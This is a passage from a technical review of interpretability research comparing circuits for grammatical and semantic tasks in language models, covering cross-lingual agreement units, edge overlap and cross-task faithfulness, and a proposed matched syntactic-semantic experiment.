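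The later study covers many more languages but goes back to selecting units by their activations. In Gemma 3 4B, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found an average overlap of 10% between Russian and English agreement units and 2% between Chinese and English ones, where chance is 1%. They also compared 90 languages on subject-verb agreement alone and found overlaps ranging from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to none for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions in a standard database, which gave 1,586 usable pairs, languages with more similar grammars tended to share more units.

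In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned directions for verb number, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies in one language and tested them in others, across fifteen languages and four models. The directions consistently transferred better than the controls, and transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The English direction that changes Spanish verbs in Gemma 2B was an early example, and in that case researchers also knew which attention head produced it.

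Grammatical similarity may not cause the sharing. In the fifteen-language study, languages with similar grammar also tended to share more tokens and cognates, and the researchers did not have enough data to separate these influences. Shared vocabulary can't fully explain the transfer, because some occurred between languages with different scripts.

A model may use different algorithms for two languages even if the units it uses for them overlap or a direction learned from one transfers to the other. Arabic, for instance, has a singular, a plural and a dual form for exactly two things. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues point out that this extra category might disrupt a direction learned from English. Their test could detect any weaker transfer, but it could not reveal how the model handles the dual.

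## Syntactic and semantic tasks compared

The overlap between circuits for two kinds of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much either circuit overlaps with one for a task unrelated to grammar. In each of five models, Hanna and colleagues found circuits for five tasks that depend on the form of language and five that depend on reasoning or knowledge, then measured how similar the circuits were.

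### Formal and functional competence

The two groups of tasks follow a distinction that Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) draw in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with "the dogs in my bedroom". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world. It draws on abilities not specific to language, namely formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning and tracking a situation as a story unfolds.

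The distinction comes from research on the human brain. A brain network, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer programs. People who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model that uses language as people do may also need separate mechanisms for formal competence. Some neuroscientists dispute this account of the brain. Hanna and colleagues take no position on it and test only whether language models have such a division.

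Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and word combinations as formal, along with syntax, because the same brain areas respond to both. They count only general knowledge about the world as functional. Their division therefore differs slightly from the one between syntax and semantics, and one of the five formal tasks is about meaning. None of the tasks involves brackets or code.

### Ten tasks in five models

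The models are the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, which have not been trained to act as assistants. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among them.

| Task | Group | Example and answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Formal | The keys on the cabinet: are | 92–98% |
| Gendered pronouns | Formal | The heroine went home because: she | 98–100% |
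| Negative polarity | Formal | The customer that the managers liked has: never, not ever | 98–100% |
| Made-up plurals | Formal | First, there was one trult. Now there are two: trults | 86–93% |
| Word categories | Formal | Roses are a type of: flower | 97–99% |
| Indirect object | Functional | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to: Mary | 55–79% |
| Entity tracking | Functional | The apple is in Box F, … Box F contains the: apple | 42–99% |
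| Coloured objects | Functional | A sentence lists an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, then a question asks for the textbook's colour: orange | 55–100% |
| Greater-than | Functional | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18: 43 or more | 87–100% |
| Capitals | Functional | France, whose capital: Paris | 93–97% |

The researchers also reversed the last task, asking for the country when given the capital.

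The circuits consist of edges, the connections through which the output of one head or MLP enters the input of a later one. Every prompt has a corrupted partner with a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". To test a circuit, the researchers run the model on the original prompt but give each component v the input

input to v = Σ z(u) over edges in the circuit + Σ z′(u) over all other edges

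where z(u) is the output of an earlier component u in the current run and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is 0 if the model behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt and 1 if it behaves as it does on the original.

For each task, Hanna and colleagues used 500 prompts and integrated gradients to estimate the effect of every edge. They ranked the edges by the absolute size of their effect and kept the fewest top-ranked edges needed to reach 85% faithfulness. A search over combinations of edges might find a smaller circuit.

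Averaged over the models, the agreement circuit contains 0.71% of the edges and the coloured-objects circuit 3.00%, more than four times as many. The circuit for gendered pronouns is also small, and those for indirect objects and entity tracking are large. However, circuit size does not follow the division into formal and functional tasks, because word categories, a formal task, need a large circuit and capitals, a functional task, need a small one. Grouping the tasks by syntax and meaning fits the sizes somewhat better, because the word-category task then counts as semantic, but the small circuit for capitals is still an exception.

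### Edges in common

The first measure of similarity is intersection over union, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median is 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. If models had a single network for formal competence, the median should be high for formal pairs and close to zero for mixed pairs.

These values are low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the coloured-objects circuit contained every edge of the agreement circuit, their overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24. Two random circuits of those sizes would have an overlap of about 0.006, and nearly all the measured overlaps are significantly above chance. The highest, 0.43, is between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Even these two similar tasks share fewer than half their edges, so an overlap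 of 0.15 is more substantial than it looks.

Grouping the tasks by their patterns of overlap puts agreement, negative polarity and made-up plurals together, but the greater-than task joins them next. The word-category task joins the indirect-object, coloured-objects and entity-tracking tasks, so on this measure too it resembles the tasks about meaning more than the tasks about grammar.

Part of the overlap comes from components that every task uses. Every circuit includes all of the model's MLPs, and most of the edges common to all circuits run from one MLP to another, at every depth. Li and Subramani had found similar general-purpose components in their circuits for unrelated tasks. Removing these common edges shrinks each circuit by at least half but lowers the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so most pairs of tasks also share some edges that aren't common to all tasks.

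Hanna and colleagues tested whether functional tasks overlap with formal ones only because their prompts are in English. They added two tasks without sentences: sums such as "25 + 3 =", tested only in Llama 3, and repeating the last of four random tokens. These two tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks, close to that of the other functional tasks, so the use of English doesn't explain the overlap.

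### Running one task's circuit on another

The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, is the faithfulness of one task's circuit on another task's prompts. For example, the researchers can give the model agreement prompts with only the edges of the negative-polarity circuit intact. Suppose the whole model scores 0.6 on agreement and −0.6 on the corrupted prompts. If it scores −0.48 with only the negative-polarity circuit intact, cross-task faithfulness is (−0.48 + 0.6) / 1.2 = 0.1.

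The median is 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between a formal and a functional task, it is 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Hanna and colleagues also grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them. All five formal tasks, including word categories, formed one group. Greater-than, indirect objects, coloured objects and entity tracking formed a second, and the two tasks about capitals formed a third.

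Because this measure accounts for how much each edge matters, it can reveal a division that edge overlap misses. Suppose two circuits of 1,000 edges each share 200. Their overlap is 200/1,800, or 0.11, regardless of which edges they share. But one circuit can do much of the other's task if the shared edges carry most of the signal, and almost none of it if those edges are minor. Formal and functional circuits share some edges, but apparently these are not enough for either to do the other's task.

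The division is clearer when the units are whole heads and MLPs or single neurons. With heads and MLPs, the circuits for agreement and negative polarity do fairly well on each other's tasks, and also on gendered pronouns and made-up plurals. However, these circuits contain about a quarter of the model's heads and MLPs, so using one on another task keeps a large part of the model. The "neurons" are coordinates of the components' outputs. Arora and colleagues found that such coordinates give much larger agreement circuits than the neurons inside MLPs do. A comparison using the neurons inside MLPs might separate the tasks more sharply.

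Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every formal task needs all of them. The edge-level evidence for this is modest. A circuit that recovers 85% of the performance on its own task typically recovers only 11% on another formal task, slightly less than functional circuits recover on each other's tasks. Circuit size also affects the results, since the large circuits for word categories and coloured objects perform best on other tasks. Cross-task faithfulness can also be too high because the borrowed circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, or too low because it lacks one connection in an otherwise complete path.

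### Indirect objects and coloured objects

The indirect object task is the best-known example of a semantic task with a describable circuit. Researchers first traced this circuit in GPT-2 Small. It detects the repeated name and copies the other one. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name such as "Bob", so neither "Mary" nor "John" is repeated and either could be the recipient.

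Other tasks use parts of this circuit too. Hanna and colleagues report that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found many of the same mechanisms in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the coloured objects task. Hanna and colleagues' own results extend this to larger models and to entity tracking. The three tasks' circuits have an average overlap of 0.27, well above the median of 0.15 for formal tasks, so some semantic tasks share more edges with each other than grammatical tasks usually do.

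The three tasks may share a mechanism for copying rather than one for understanding situations. In each, the prompt contains several candidates and the model has to repeat the right one. The task of repeating a random token, which involves no situation, also overlaps slightly more with these three than with most other tasks. But sharing edges does not make the circuits interchangeable, since the three tasks form a much less distinct group when measured by cross-task faithfulness.

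### From Dallas to Austin

Recalling facts can also involve a few neurons with roles that people can interpret. Arora and colleagues asked the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B fifty questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing down the intermediate step.

The researchers scored the neurons by relevance patching, without partner prompts. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups in a different model using learned features instead of neurons.

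Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations of each group by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state. The most influential "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had a consistent effect across the questions. Scaling its activation alone to between zero and twice the normal value changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

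These neurons resemble those in agreement circuits, where some represent the subject's number and others promote the matching verb. But the clean diagram shows only 23 of the 257 neurons, which the researchers chose because their descriptions made sense. Some are less specific than their group's name suggests. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The total of 257 is also not comparable with the 200 neurons that suffice for agreement in a closely related model, because the researchers reached it by applying a cut-off to individual neurons rather than by aiming for a target level of faithfulness.

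### Semantic roles

A semantic role is the part that something plays in an event, such as the goal of a delivery or the instrument used for it. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for circuits for eight semantic roles in three Pythia models and a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters. Their minimal pairs resemble those used for agreement. After "The courier delivered the package to the", the model should predict a goal such as "office", and after "The courier delivered the package with the", an instrument such as "truck". Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, and the researchers kept only pairs where the model's top prediction was right for both.

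They report compact circuits, in which 20 heads and MLPs account for about 90% of the attribution, the total estimated effect. However, they had already reduced each circuit to its 200 strongest edges, and they counted only those edges when scoring a head or MLP. In Pythia-1B, the resulting circuits contain 31 to 36 components, between a fifth and a quarter of the model's heads and MLPs. Hanna and colleagues' circuits of heads and MLPs, which reached 85% faithfulness, contain a similar share.

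Faithfulness is the weakest part of the evidence. It fluctuated during training even though the circuits' size and structure changed smoothly. The faithfulness of the circuit for the beneficiary (the person an action is for) rose sharply at step 50,000, then fell and only partly recovered. That circuit never met the researchers' criterion for being indispensable. The instrument circuit met the criterion at step 32, which is surprising because Pythia-1B still cannot make verbs agree with their subjects at step 512.

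It is also uncertain whether these circuits identify roles. The prompts in a pair differ only in the preposition, so a model could succeed by predicting nouns that often follow "to the" and "with the", without identifying who did what. The circuits for instrument and location were about as faithful when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, which is some evidence that these circuits don't depend on one fixed wording.

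Different roles mostly use different components, so there is no sign of one mechanism for all roles. The researchers found more overlap between models. Of the 30 most important components, about 20 were the same in Pythia-1B and the LLaMA model, an overlap of 0.51, although the overlap between their edges was only 0.14. The component overlap probably overstates the similarity. Each layer has only one MLP, so two models that rely on most of their MLPs will have many components in common. A head's number within its layer is also arbitrary, so two heads with the same number in different models may do different jobs.

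Other semantic abilities look less localised. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas) merged the vectors of the words in each phrase at different layers of eight models, then tested whether the models could still match definitions to words or name categories and synonyms. It concludes that models combine word meanings across many layers rather than at a particular depth. These abilities could still depend on a circuit with clear parts, since Pythia-1B's agreement circuit also extends from layer 1 to layer 15.

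Circuits for semantic tasks can therefore be small and reused too. Even in the weight-sparse code models, the circuit for tracking a variable's type had fewer connections to the rest of the model than the one for nested lists.

### Why agreement has an advantage

The circuits for agreement and coloured objects differ fourfold in size, but the tasks differ in much besides syntax. For agreement, the model has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural, which a single signed direction can represent. In the coloured-objects example, it has to link three colours to three objects and then find the colour of the object in the question. Bracket matching in Pythia-1B takes four dimensions for each place on the stack, which suggests that the amount of information matters within syntax too.

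The corrupted prompts for agreement also change only the number of one noun, while those for coloured objects change both the colours and the object in the question. The estimated effect of an edge is proportional to the difference between a component's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, so changing more of the prompt can add more edges to the circuit.

Even the 85% threshold means different things for different tasks, because Hanna and colleagues used differences in probability for agreement and word categories but differences in logits for coloured objects and indirect objects. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If these are the only two words the model considers, a circuit that is 85% faithful in probability is only 70% faithful in logits. If nearly all the probability goes to other words, the same 85%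 can correspond to about 92% in logits. The agreement circuit could therefore look either smaller or larger than it would if it had been measured in logits.

The models are also better at most of the formal tasks. Accuracy on indirect objects is only 55 to 79%, and prompts that a model gets wrong may add edges unrelated to solving the task. The accuracy gap is partly due to scoring. For agreement, a model only has to rank the right verb forms above the wrong ones, while for indirect objects, the right name has to be its top prediction among all tokens.

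The choice of tasks affects the results for both syntax and semantics. Circuit methods work best when the answer is a single token, the prompt follows a template and the model usually succeeds. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models generally do it poorly. The semantic tasks are therefore among the easiest to study, and a wider selection might make semantics look much less tidy. Agreement is also one of the simplest parts of syntax, so it can't represent grammar as a whole.

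The format of the answers might explain some of the division in cross-task faithfulness, since circuits might transfer between tasks whose answers have the same format. In four of the five formal tasks, the model chooses between two forms according to a two-valued property of an earlier word or phrase, such as whether it is singular or plural, male or female, negated or not. In three of the functional tasks, the model copies an item from the prompt. However, answer format would not explain why word categories belong with the formal tasks.

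### A matched comparison

A fairer test would pair each syntactic task with a semantic one that makes the same demands, as in these examples.

| | Syntactic task | Semantic task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The robins near the big red hammer | The robin near the hammer is a |
| Partner | The robin near the big red hammer | The chisel near the hammer is a |
| Answers to compare | are, is | bird, tool |

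Both prompts have seven words, and in both the second word determines the answer while a later noun points to the wrong one. Each prompt's partner differs only in that second word. As in the study of semantic roles, the words should be single tokens, so that every position has a counterpart in the partner prompt.

The number of steps is the hardest thing to match, because researchers don't know how many steps a model takes until they have traced its circuit. Before then, they can match only the steps that each task seems to require. In this pair, both tasks require the model to classify a noun and carry the result to the end of the prompt.

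Researchers could match accuracy across the two tasks by keeping only the pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly, as Aljaafari and colleagues did. A model can be equally accurate on two tasks but much more confident on one, so the average logit difference should also be similar on both. The search method, the ablation and the measure of faithfulness should be the same for both tasks.

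A second pair of tasks could have four possible answers each, for example four types of closing bracket for the syntactic task and the categories bird, tool, fruit and metal for the semantic task. If both circuits grow by a similar amount when the number of answers rises from two to four, the amount of information explains circuit size better than the difference between syntax and semantics does. If the syntactic circuits remain smaller and also work better on new sentence patterns, syntax probably has cleaner mechanisms.

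Two more controls would make the overlap figures easier to interpret. Researchers could repeat the search on separate prompts for the same task to measure how much overlap to expect when the mechanism is the same. They could also choose tasks at random from long lists, such as the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP and a comparable list of semantic relations, to reduce the bias towards tasks that look tractable.

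The same tasks could test whether answer format explains the division in cross-task faithfulness. If it does, the circuit for choosing between "are" and "is" should perform about as well at choosing between "bird" and "tool" as at another two-way choice in grammar. If grammar explains the division, the circuit should perform clearly better on the other grammatical task.
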